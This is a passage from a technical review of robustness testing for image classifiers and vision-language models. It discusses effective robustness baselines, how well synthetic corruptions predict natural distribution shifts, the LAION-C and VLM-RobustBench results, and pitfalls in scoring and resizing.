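Learned noise causes several times as many failures as noise from the three standard distributions at the same maximum strength. A tester who compared only the standard distributions could wrongly conclude that the choice of distribution hardly matters, because those three agree within about two points.

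Wang and colleagues call NPPR a lower bound, but their estimate of it is not one, because training may not find the most harmful distribution and the true minimum may be lower. Their comparison of generators shows that this happens. A generator that adapts its noise to each image should be able to do at least as much damage as one that ignores the image, since it could ignore the image too. Yet the estimate was 84.17% for the adaptive generator and 73.25% for the one that ignored the image. A generator that adapted only to the image's true label gave 64.88%. A cautious tester would train several generators and report the lowest result.

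The learned distribution also contains no information from real cameras. It depends on the classifier under test, so different classifiers are tested on different noise. A low score means that harmful noise exists within the budget, but that noise may be rare. A tester with recordings from the relevant cameras could restrict the set to distributions that resemble those recordings, which would make the score better reflect actual use.

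In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) moved from noise to corruptions that might occur in a hospital. They tested two networks on PathMNIST, which contains 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, including 7,180 test images. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly.

| Corruption | PR of ResNet-18 (%) | PR of ResNet-50 (%) |
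|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20 | 40.74 |
| Defocus blur | 66.03 | 72.32 |
| Brightness increased | 62.84 | 67.91 |
| Brightness reduced | 76.83 | 77.03 |
| Colour saturation | 77.03 | 76.89 |

Both networks failed on most motion-blurred images, an effect far larger than any uncertainty from the size of the test set. The study also concludes that ResNet-50's better clean accuracy does not consistently make it more robust. The saturation scores support this only weakly, because they differ by 0.14 points and each has a sampling error of about one point.

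These perturbations are much closer to real faults than uniform noise is. But the paper does not report the strengths of its corruptions or the distribution they were drawn from, so a hospital cannot use a PR of 40% under an unstated amount of blur to work out how often its own microscope would cause a wrong diagnosis.

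## Separating robustness from accuracy, and testing whether one kind predicts another

A classifier that is more accurate on clear photographs is usually more accurate on blurred ones too. A higher score on blurred photographs may therefore reflect better accuracy overall rather than a special ability to cope with blur. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. Model A is 80% accurate on a standard test set and 75% accurate on a changed one. Model B falls from 90% to 76%. B gets slightly more of the changed images right, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

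A company that has to use one of the two classifiers on the changed images should choose B, but a researcher looking for ways to make classifiers less sensitive to change would learn more from A.

Taori and colleagues study distribution shifts, which are differences between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified photographs and synthetic if software has altered them. ImageNet-C's fog is therefore synthetic, even though it imitates real fog. A natural shift can come from natural perturbations, such as the changes between neighbouring video frames, or from collecting a new set of photographs.

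### Effective and relative robustness

To compare a model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect, a tester first needs that expectation. Taori and colleagues took it from 78 standard models, which had been trained on ImageNet alone with no attempt to make them robust. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line once both axes used the logit scale:

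logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit scale plots accuracy as the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers about the same distance as a rise from 50% to 67%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best straight-line fits.

The baseline β gives the expected accuracy on the changed images for a standard accuracy x:

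β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is accuracy on the changed images beyond this expectation, and relative robustness is the change in that accuracy when someone applies a technique to a model:

effective robustness: ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

relative robustness: τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

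In these formulas, acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed test set, and f′ is the model f after the technique is applied.

Suppose, for models A and B, that the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −1.04. (These two values are invented.)

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Its logit | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Logit after adding b | 0.35 | 1.16 |
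| Expected accuracy on changed images | 58.6% | 76.1% |
| Actual accuracy on changed images | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +16.4 points | −0.1 points |

Compared with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy, B does about as well on the changed images and A does much better. A's relative robustness, τ, depends on which model its makers started from. If they applied their technique to an ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy, it raised accuracy on the changed images from 58.6% to 75%, and τ is +16.4. If they started from B, the technique lowered accuracy on those images by one point, and τ is −1. Taori and colleagues therefore want a technique to score above zero on both effective and relative robustness.

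The example also shows why the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness by itself. On this baseline, an ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy loses 21 points, while one with 90% loses 14. The drop shrinks as standard accuracy rises, even though none of these models is more robust than the trend predicts.

In practice, ρ is often small. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6, so its ρ was +1.1. GoogLeNet, a much older and less accurate network, had a ρ of +1.0 on the same test. A one-point advantage for a single model is therefore hard to distinguish from the ordinary scatter around the line.

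The calculation also assumes that a line fits the data. The fit was close for ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00) but looser for the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust (0.83), whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, the trend bent. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the two sides separately. It is therefore worth plotting some ordinary models on a new test set before computing ρ, to check that a line fits.

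### Synthetic tests as predictors of natural shifts

The full testbed has 204 models and 213 test conditions. Taori and colleagues list 78 standard models, 86 that use methods meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet, but these add up to only 194. The synthetic conditions include PGD attacks with small budgets and ImageNet-C's corruptions, both loaded from stored files and computed in memory.

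For every model outside the standard group, they computed effective robustness under each synthetic and each natural shift, then correlated the two across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a synthetic test perfectly predicts which models do unexpectedly well on the natural one.

| Natural test | Correlation with average over corruptions | Correlation with average over attacks |
|---|---|---|
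| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that current synthetic measures predict natural robustness weakly at most. This fairly summarises the results for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but fits the video results less well. The video tests, which use neighbouring frames, are the only ones in the table made of natural perturbations in the strict sense, and their correlation with robustness to attacks reaches 0.84. That high figure comes largely from the adversarially trained models, which do unexpectedly well on both attacks and video. It is much weaker evidence about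 whether a small gain on ImageNet-C would carry over to video.

The main exception to the disappointing results was training on larger and more diverse data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of +2.1, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached +1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.2, so dataset size alone does not explain the gains.

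Taori and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. Accuracy changed with the amount of data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also describes effective robustness as unaffected by training set size when the distribution stays the same. Adding more photographs of the same kind raises a classifier's accuracy on both test sets and moves it along the line, but moving it above the line apparently requires different photographs.

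All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains are out of date, but the method of checking a synthetic test against a natural one applies to any set of models.

### Whether adversarial training helps against natural perturbations

Adversarial training usually does not make a classifier more accurate, but it does make predictions steadier than one would expect from a model of the same accuracy.

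On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with anchor frames as the standard test and the worst neighbouring frames as the changed one, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness (ρ) of +6.7 points and an average relative robustness (τ) of −8.5 points. The two averages cover different groups, because τ requires a matching model without the technique and Taori and colleagues computed it only for versions of ResNet-50. Those versions had an average ρ of +4.3 points. So adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average, but left it 4.3 points above that of other networks with equally low accuracy on anchor frames. On YTBB-Robust the drop was much smaller, with an average τ of −0.7 points, and some models gained.

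Individual results from Shankar and colleagues show how this happens. Each entry gives accuracy on the anchors, then on the worst frames, with the drop in brackets.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 67.5 → 52.5 (15.0) | 57.0 → 43.8 (13.2) |
| ResNet-50, trained with JPEG compression | 68.8 → 53.2 (15.6) | 62.3 → 45.7 (16.6) |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3 → 40.8 (13.5) | 53.6 → 43.2 (10.4) |
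| VGG-11, ordinary | 57.3 → 41.3 (16.0) | 54.7 → 38.4 (16.3) |

(The main text of the paper prints a drop of 12.4 for the adversarially trained model on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Its accuracies and its appendix both give 13.5.)

The adversarially trained network has smaller drops in accuracy than VGG-11, which recognises about as many anchors. But an ordinary ResNeXt-101 scores 73.3% on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors and 57.2% on the worst frames, both about 16 points higher than the adversarially trained network, so it is the better choice for a user who wants correct labels, even though the adversarially trained network is steadier.

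The JPEG row is an example of what Shankar and colleagues call noise augmentation. They suspected that damage from video compression was causing the errors, so they tested networks trained with one corruption each, including noise, blur and JPEG compression. None reduced the drop substantially. On YTBB-Robust, the JPEG-trained network is over five points more accurate than the ordinary one on the anchors but only 1.9 points more accurate on the worst frames, so its drop is larger. The training therefore did harm as measured by the drop but helped slightly as measured by relative robustness, though that gain is within the margin of error.

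Other tests agree that the benefit depends on the perturbation and the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing cut prediction flips by 41% on ImageNet-P, but on YouTube frames Gu and colleagues found a gain in conditional accuracy of only 0.8% for one small network, MobileNet-V1, and no consistent gain across designs. One reason is that ImageNet-P rewards stable predictions even when they are wrong, while conditional accuracy does not. Gu and colleagues also kept only models within 1.2% of their original accuracy, which excludes models that became more stable but lost much of their accuracy.

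Adversarial training can harm performance under fog and loss of contrast, as Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and Taori and colleagues confirmed for contrast on ImageNet. It did well on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained network gained on both measures, with a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7. But these renditions are not perturbed photographs, so the result matters more for recognising artwork than for coping with a bad camera. In 2025, *PRBench* found gains from adversarial training under random pixel noise, but when the noise was mild, they did not make up for the accuracy lost on clean images.

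An alternative is to train on natural perturbations. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks first on clean images and then on clean and perturbed versions together. They tested six perturbations, including occlusion, blur and elastic deformation, on six datasets. They report that this training performed better than adversarial training on clean, naturally perturbed and even adversarial images. Natural perturbed training was also much faster, because the adversarial training needed ten steps to compute each attack.

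To make the comparison fair, they set every perturbation to lower a standard network's accuracy by about ten points. On CIFAR-10, an attack needed a mean squared pixel change of only 0.02 to do this, compared with 11.79 for Gaussian noise and 602.61 for a wave distortion. The attacks in this comparison were very weak, since attacks at the perturbation budgets used on RobustBench reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero. The result is good evidence for training on the changes one expects, but it gives little reason to think such training could replace a defence against serious attackers.

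### Two opposite rankings of corruptions

Collecting and labelling video is expensive, so it would be useful to know which simple corruption best predicts a model's performance on it. Gu and colleagues measured the conditional accuracy of 24 models on video and under ten synthetic changes, and correlated the results. The correlation with video was 0.97 for small translations and 0.96 for saturation, so they recommended these two as substitutes for video. The table compares their correlations with those of Taori and colleagues for the worst neighbouring frame, with the corruptions computed in memory. Taori and colleagues did not include translation.

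| Corruption | Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues, YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

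The best predictors in one study are among the worst in the other. Taori and colleagues attribute this mainly to standard accuracy, which Gu and colleagues did not control for. Conditional accuracy leaves out the anchors a model gets wrong, but a more accurate model is still more likely to get the next frame right. If accuracy also helps under saturation, the two scores will rise together even if neither affects the other.

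A partial correlation shows how large this effect can be. It estimates the correlation between video robustness v and saturation robustness s among models of equal accuracy a:

(r_vs − r_va × r_sa) / √[(1 − r_va²)(1 − r_sa²)]

If accuracy correlated at 0.97 with both scores, an invented but plausible figure, controlling for it would reduce the observed correlation of 0.96 to (0.96 − 0.941)/(1 − 0.941), or about 0.32, which is close to what Taori and colleagues found.

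The choice of models also affects these correlations. Gu and colleagues used the same light preprocessing, without colour changes, for all 24 models. The fine-tuned half were all more accurate than the rest, so some of the correlation may reflect the benefit of training on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues computed their correlations over models trained for robustness or with extra data, generally without video frames. Many were adversarially trained, and such models tend to do well on noise and JPEG compression, badly on contrast, and unexpectedly well on neighbouring frames. These models alone could produce both the 0.80 correlation for JPEG compression and the −0.61 for contrast.

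The two studies also scored the frames differently. One averaged over single, unreviewed neighbouring frames, and the other took the worst result from about 20 reviewed ones.

A more direct test is to train a model on a corruption and see whether it gets better on video. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained with saturation changes. It lost only 1% of accuracy under saturation changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary model, but on video it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary model. Robustness to saturation therefore added almost no robustness on video. Gu and colleagues' stand-ins may still help someone who has trained several ordinary networks similarly and wants to guess which will be best on video, but they should not be used to judge a technique that acts on colour directly.

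A mixed set of corruptions may predict natural robustness better than any single one. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues sorted corruptions into categories and built many small benchmarks of six corruptions each, drawn equally from two, three or six categories. On every natural test set they tried, the more categories a benchmark covered, the better its scores correlated with robustness to natural corruptions. With only six corruptions to choose, adding one from a new category is therefore more useful than adding a second kind of noise. This may also partly explain why the plain average over corruptions did so poorly in Taori and colleagues' testbed, since that average includes several noises and blurs.

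### Whether more accurate models are more robust

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from relative mCE that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, despite a large gain in accuracy. Gu and colleagues concluded that more accurate models are more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C results are enough to show that these conclusions differ mostly because of how robustness is calculated. The table is calculated from their published errors.

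| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Points lost | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Corrupted accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 37% | 51% |
| Factor by which the odds of a right answer fall | 4.9 | 5.0 |

ResNet-50 is slightly less robust than AlexNet when measured by the percentage points of accuracy lost to corruption, which relative mCE compares. But it keeps a much larger share of its accuracy, a rough substitute for conditional accuracy, and is much more robust by that measure. The two networks are almost equal on the logit scale, because corruption divides the odds of a right answer by about five for both. Two networks are too few to fit a baseline, but a line with a slope of 1 on this scale would pass close to both, and both would have almost no effective robustness.

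Subtraction works better for ImageNet-C, whose images are harder by design, than for neighbouring frames. Gu and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more robust to changes in saturation, hue and brightness, but that accuracy did not predict robustness to the noisier distortions. A benchmark weighted towards noise and blur will therefore make progress look slower than one weighted towards colour.

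The experimental set-up can even reverse the measured relationship between accuracy and robustness. An earlier study by Azulay and Weiss found modern networks more sensitive to small image shifts, while Gu and colleagues found the more accurate networks less sensitive. Azulay and Weiss trained on full-sized images and tested on images placed inside a larger frame. Gu and colleagues argue that this introduced a large change in addition to the shift. They instead moved the crop within the photograph, which left no empty border.

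The dispute matters little for choosing a product. Shankar and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between accuracy on anchors and accuracy on worst frames, so a more accurate ordinary model is generally the safer choice even if its ρ is zero. Effective robustness helps determine what caused an improvement. If a new technique raises accuracy on corrupted images by four points, and the baseline predicts a four-point gain from the model's higher clean accuracy, an easier way to reach the same clean accuracy would probably have worked as well.

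### When the models were trained on different data

Effective robustness compares a model with others that have the same accuracy on a standard test set, usually ImageNet. A model trained on other data scores lower on ImageNet than on images like those it was trained on. The baseline therefore predicts low accuracy for it on other test sets, and the model looks robust when it exceeds that prediction. CLIP, for example, seemed to have far more effective robustness than any earlier model.

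*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) showed that the choice of standard test can change which models appear more robust. It compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC.

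Their solution is to use both standard tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

which is a plane instead of a line. To fit it they needed models with many combinations of x and y, so they trained networks on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. YFCC has no class labels, and they made a labelled test set by matching captions with the names of ImageNet classes. They did the same for LAION, another collection of captioned images.

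Averaged over four natural shifts, the effective robustness of the LAION models fell from +5.96 points with the single baseline to zero with the double baseline. For the YFCC models, it fell from +2.59 to +0.77 points. The change was largest on ImageNet-R. There, in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation between models, and the two accuracies together explained 98%.

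Adding a second accuracy cannot worsen the fit to the models used for fitting, so a better test is how well the plane predicts other models. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used in the fit, adding the second accuracy cut the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. These models still scored 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, so the correction does not remove every advantage.

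CLIP's accuracy on unusual images is still real and useful, but the explanation is now that CLIP is good at the kinds of images it was trained on, rather than that it has a special resistance to change. The same objection could apply to the gains from extra data in the 2020 testbed, though Shi and colleagues did not retest those models.

The correction also requires a test set that matches each model's training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be applied directly to large models whose training data are private, or to models whose training methods substantially change the mix of images. They also warn that a test such as ImageNet-R may no longer be a distribution shift for a model trained on a large part of the web.

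## Testing models trained on web images

Like ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C is a weaker test for models trained on web images, because their training data may already include similar images. People post blurred, grainy and heavily compressed photographs every day, so a training set of billions of web images contains many of them. A model's ImageNet-C score may reflect training on such images as much as any ability to handle kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

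Mintun and colleagues' networks needed very few examples of a corruption to learn it, so corrupted photographs could raise a model's score even if they are rare in a web collection.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A delivery company whose cameras take blurred pictures of parcels can still use ImageNet-C's blur scores, because it only needs a model that handles blur, whether or not the model was trained on it. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models generalise better cannot rely on the scores, and neither can an engineer who uses the 15 corruptions as a stand-in for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

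### Six distortions that are rare on the web

*LAION-C*, published in June 2025, introduces a benchmark for models trained on web images. Its distortions are so artificial that few web images should contain them, and each has five intensities. The benchmark is named after LAION, the collection of captioned web images.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Mildest setting | Strongest setting |
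|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | shifts rectangular regions sideways and misaligns the colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image as short, slanted strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | scatters circles, squares and stars over the image | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
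| Stickers | pastes on 16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |

(The paper's text treats the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but its table calls them tile sizes, and only that reading makes the distortion harder at each step.)

The researchers merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and removed ambiguous pictures by hand. That left 273 photographs per category, from which they made 131,040 distorted images in total. They set the distortion intensities so that at the strongest one, either people or ViT-Base would do no better than guessing.

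As one of three kinds of evidence that these images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found photographs with similar damage. The search shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions occur in the training data, but not how often, or how much of a model's score they explain. Measuring their effect on the score would require training two copies of a model, one with such photographs and one without.

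The second kind of evidence is LAION-C's difficulty. On versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 categories, models' scores plateaued on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. This is weak evidence by itself, because any kind of distortion will make a model fail if it is strong enough, and the researchers chose intensities strong enough to do so.

The third is a distance between collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network converts every image into a list of features, and each collection is summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features:

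FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With features from a CLIP model, the FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence than how difficult the images are for models, since it does not depend on whether any model gets the label right. But FID compares whole collections, so a few thousand glitched pictures among hundreds of millions would hardly change LAION's average, even though they might be enough for a model to learn from.

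### Models and people on LAION-C

The researchers tested 58 vision models on the benchmark, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000 images. For comparison, 19 students classified 600 images each in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier human studies, so their accuracy reflects more than a first glance. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities.

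| Classifier | LAION-C average | Glitched | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 78.2 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 |
| ViT-Huge, trained on LAION | 57.3 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 20.8 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
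| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 65.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 46.2 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 71.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 |

*LAION-C* concludes that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The models' overall average is clearly higher, but the whole lead comes from the last three columns. On mosaics, lines and glitches, EVA02-L averages 63.3% and the best human observers average 64.0%.

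The "best person" is also a composite of the top human scores on each distortion. Each student apparently saw only two distortions, so each top score is the best of about six people on 300 images each, with a margin of error of five or six points. Gaps of a few points on the first three distortions therefore mean little.

The lead on shapes and stickers is harder to interpret. At the strongest setting, these cover more than 90% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models recognise what is left of the background. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it may pass this test but fail on a boat in a car park. The researchers also suggest that training by filling in hidden parts of images, as the EVA models did, may have helped. If so, mostly covered pictures are less unfamiliar to those models than the test intended.

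The published figures for shapes and stickers also conflict. The paper's main results give the LAION-trained ViT-Huge 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but the figures in its breakdown by intensity average 12.3% on shapes and 45.4% on stickers. Anyone who relies on those two columns should recompute them from the released images.

To test whether the scores were low because the distortions destroy the picture, the researchers trained the same ViT-Huge on 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its average rose from about 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contain enough information for a classifier, though not necessarily information that a person would use. The experiment also shows how quickly the benchmark would lose its value if developers trained on it, and the researchers ask them not to.

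LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models more similarly than the argument about familiarity might suggest. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two tests was 0.66. The tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order and 17% in opposite orders, and τ is the difference between these shares.

The drawback of LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions is that they are not natural perturbations. One replaces the image with a mosaic of other photographs, which no camera does, and a score of 67.5% can't be used to estimate the error rate in rain. Six distortions are also a small sample of those a model has never seen. LAION-C is therefore of little use to a buyer who knows the conditions a model will face. It is most useful for checking claims about generalisation, because a model that ranks far higher on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C may owe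 part of its ImageNet-C rank to training on similar distortions.

### Mild changes that do a lot of damage

GPT-4o and Gemini are vision-language models, which take an image together with a question and answer in words. The most detailed recent test of how such models handle damaged images comes from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. It has 49 types of perturbation, 42 of them at three severities and seven that are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The March 2026 version compares nine models with openly available parameters:

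- Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters
- InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion
- Molmo2 with 4 and 8 billion
- Gemma 3 with 12 billion

*VLM-RobustBench* separately tests two more Qwen models, which write out their reasoning. A later conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings. GPT-5.4-mini is the newest model in any study discussed here, so the figures describe models from before the second half of 2026.

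The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level problems with ten options each. The table gives the average loss on MMBench for some of the settings. The first three figures are calculated from published ratios.

| Perturbation | Severity | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | high | 31 |
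| Elastic transformation | high | 25 |
| Zoom blur | high | 12 |
| Vertical flip | on/off | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | on/off | 10.1 |
| Glass blur | low | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | on/off | 6.9 |
| Greyscale | on/off | 3.2 |
| Reduced brightness | high | 1.6 |

Most perturbations did little harm. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the low-severity corruptions lowered MMBench scores by at most one point. The large losses came from a few changes to resolution and geometry, while noise, compression and colour changes usually did less damage. Saxena and colleagues suggest this is because the models' vision networks cut an image into small patches, and local distortion makes the patches look unlike those in training. They did not test this explanation.

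Some of the ten-point losses from flips and colour inversion could come from scoring correct descriptions of the altered picture as wrong. Flipping an image can change which side the dog is on, and inverting its colours can change the colour of the car, so a question about either can have a different correct answer.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity predicts difficulty poorly. Their main example is that mild glass blur reduces accuracy five times as much as severe darkening. This is not very surprising, since the severity levels of different corruptions share no common scale. More interestingly, glass blur reduced accuracy most at its mildest setting and least at its strongest, on both question sets. Either the models really are more accurate under heavier glass blur, or the three settings are not in order of visible damage. Measuring the images with VIF, as Shen and colleagues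 did, would help determine which.

For each model and corruption, they also checked whether a stronger setting ever lowered the score less than a weaker one, and found that it often did. They rule out sampling variation because every image received the same corruption each time, but this removes randomness only in the corruption, not in the choice of questions. One MMBench answer is worth 0.12 points, and if a corruption is harmless at all three levels, the order of the three losses is random. Five of the six possible orders count as violations. The check would be more informative if it covered only corruptions that lower the score by several points.

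### Questions that do not need the image

Qwen3-VL-4B answered 40.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with no image at all. Random guessing gives about 28%, according to *ChEF* (2023), an earlier evaluation of such models. Blurring a picture that the model doesn't need will rarely change its answer, so the raw loss of accuracy understates the damage to its vision. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss by what the image contributes:

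relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. But having the image raised scores by 46.7 points on MMBench, averaged over the models, and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Relative to that benefit, the blur did more harm on MMMU-Pro, where it removed about 45% of the benefit, compared with about 17% on MMBench.

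The ratio becomes unreliable when the image contributes little. On MMMU-Pro, the image added only 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, and the model's average relative corruption error was −6.8%, meaning it did slightly better on corrupted images. The gain was half a point, or fewer than three of 532 questions, and is probably due to chance. This model has the best relative score on MMMU-Pro but nearly the lowest clean accuracy. Like the classifier that always answers "toucan", it has little accuracy to lose when images are corrupted.

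Some questions are uninformative because every model answers them correctly, whatever happens to the picture. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, argue that existing datasets consist largely of questions that separate models poorly, which hides real differences in robustness. A tester can find and remove such questions by running a few models first, but should then compare other models on the questions that remain, because a filter can depend strongly on the models used for it, as ImageNet-D shows.

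### Scoring answers in free text

A vision-language model's answer can be harder to score than a classifier's label, because the model may describe a toucan as "a tropical bird with a large beak" without naming it. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, accepted an answer to a question if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Under that rule, "It is not possible to tell" matches the reference "no", because "not" begins with those letters. For captions, one shared word of three letters or more was enough, so "a man riding a horse" would match "a man holding an umbrella" because both contain "man".

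With this scoring, a model with half a billion parameters had 92.2% of its captions accepted, against 91.0% for one about 15 times as large. Erol warns that this does not show equal quality. In a robustness test, a loose rule also hides damage, because a model may miss the horse in a blurred picture but still name the man and have its caption accepted. Multiple choice avoids this problem but lets the model guess.

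A tester can also score consistency instead of correctness, as *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) does.

### Resizing, and answers that vary by themselves

Software usually resizes an image before a vision-language model processes it, and this can change the strength of a corruption. Suppose a tester applies a two-pixel blur to a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. If the software then shrinks the photograph to 400 pixels wide, the blur shrinks to a fifth of a pixel and practically disappears. The same two-pixel blur would be ten times as strong relative to the objects in the picture if the tester applied it after the resizing.

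Models also resize images differently. Some, such as Qwen2.5-VL, divide a large image into more pieces instead of shrinking it to a fixed size, so the same file can reach two models with different amounts of detail. A report should state the size of the original, the size the model received, and the stage at which the corruption was added. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the stage in its test, with 33 kinds of corruption spread over the whole path from the user's camera to the model. *RoboStressBench* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, Res-Bench, for inputs of varying resolution.

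Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model often picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so its answer can change even when the image doesn't. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, switched this randomness off, which makes runs comparable. If a product uses random sampling, the tester should ask the same question about each clean image twice. If the two answers disagree on 4% of questions, and answers on clean and blurred images disagree on 7%, the blur accounts for about three of the seven percentage points.

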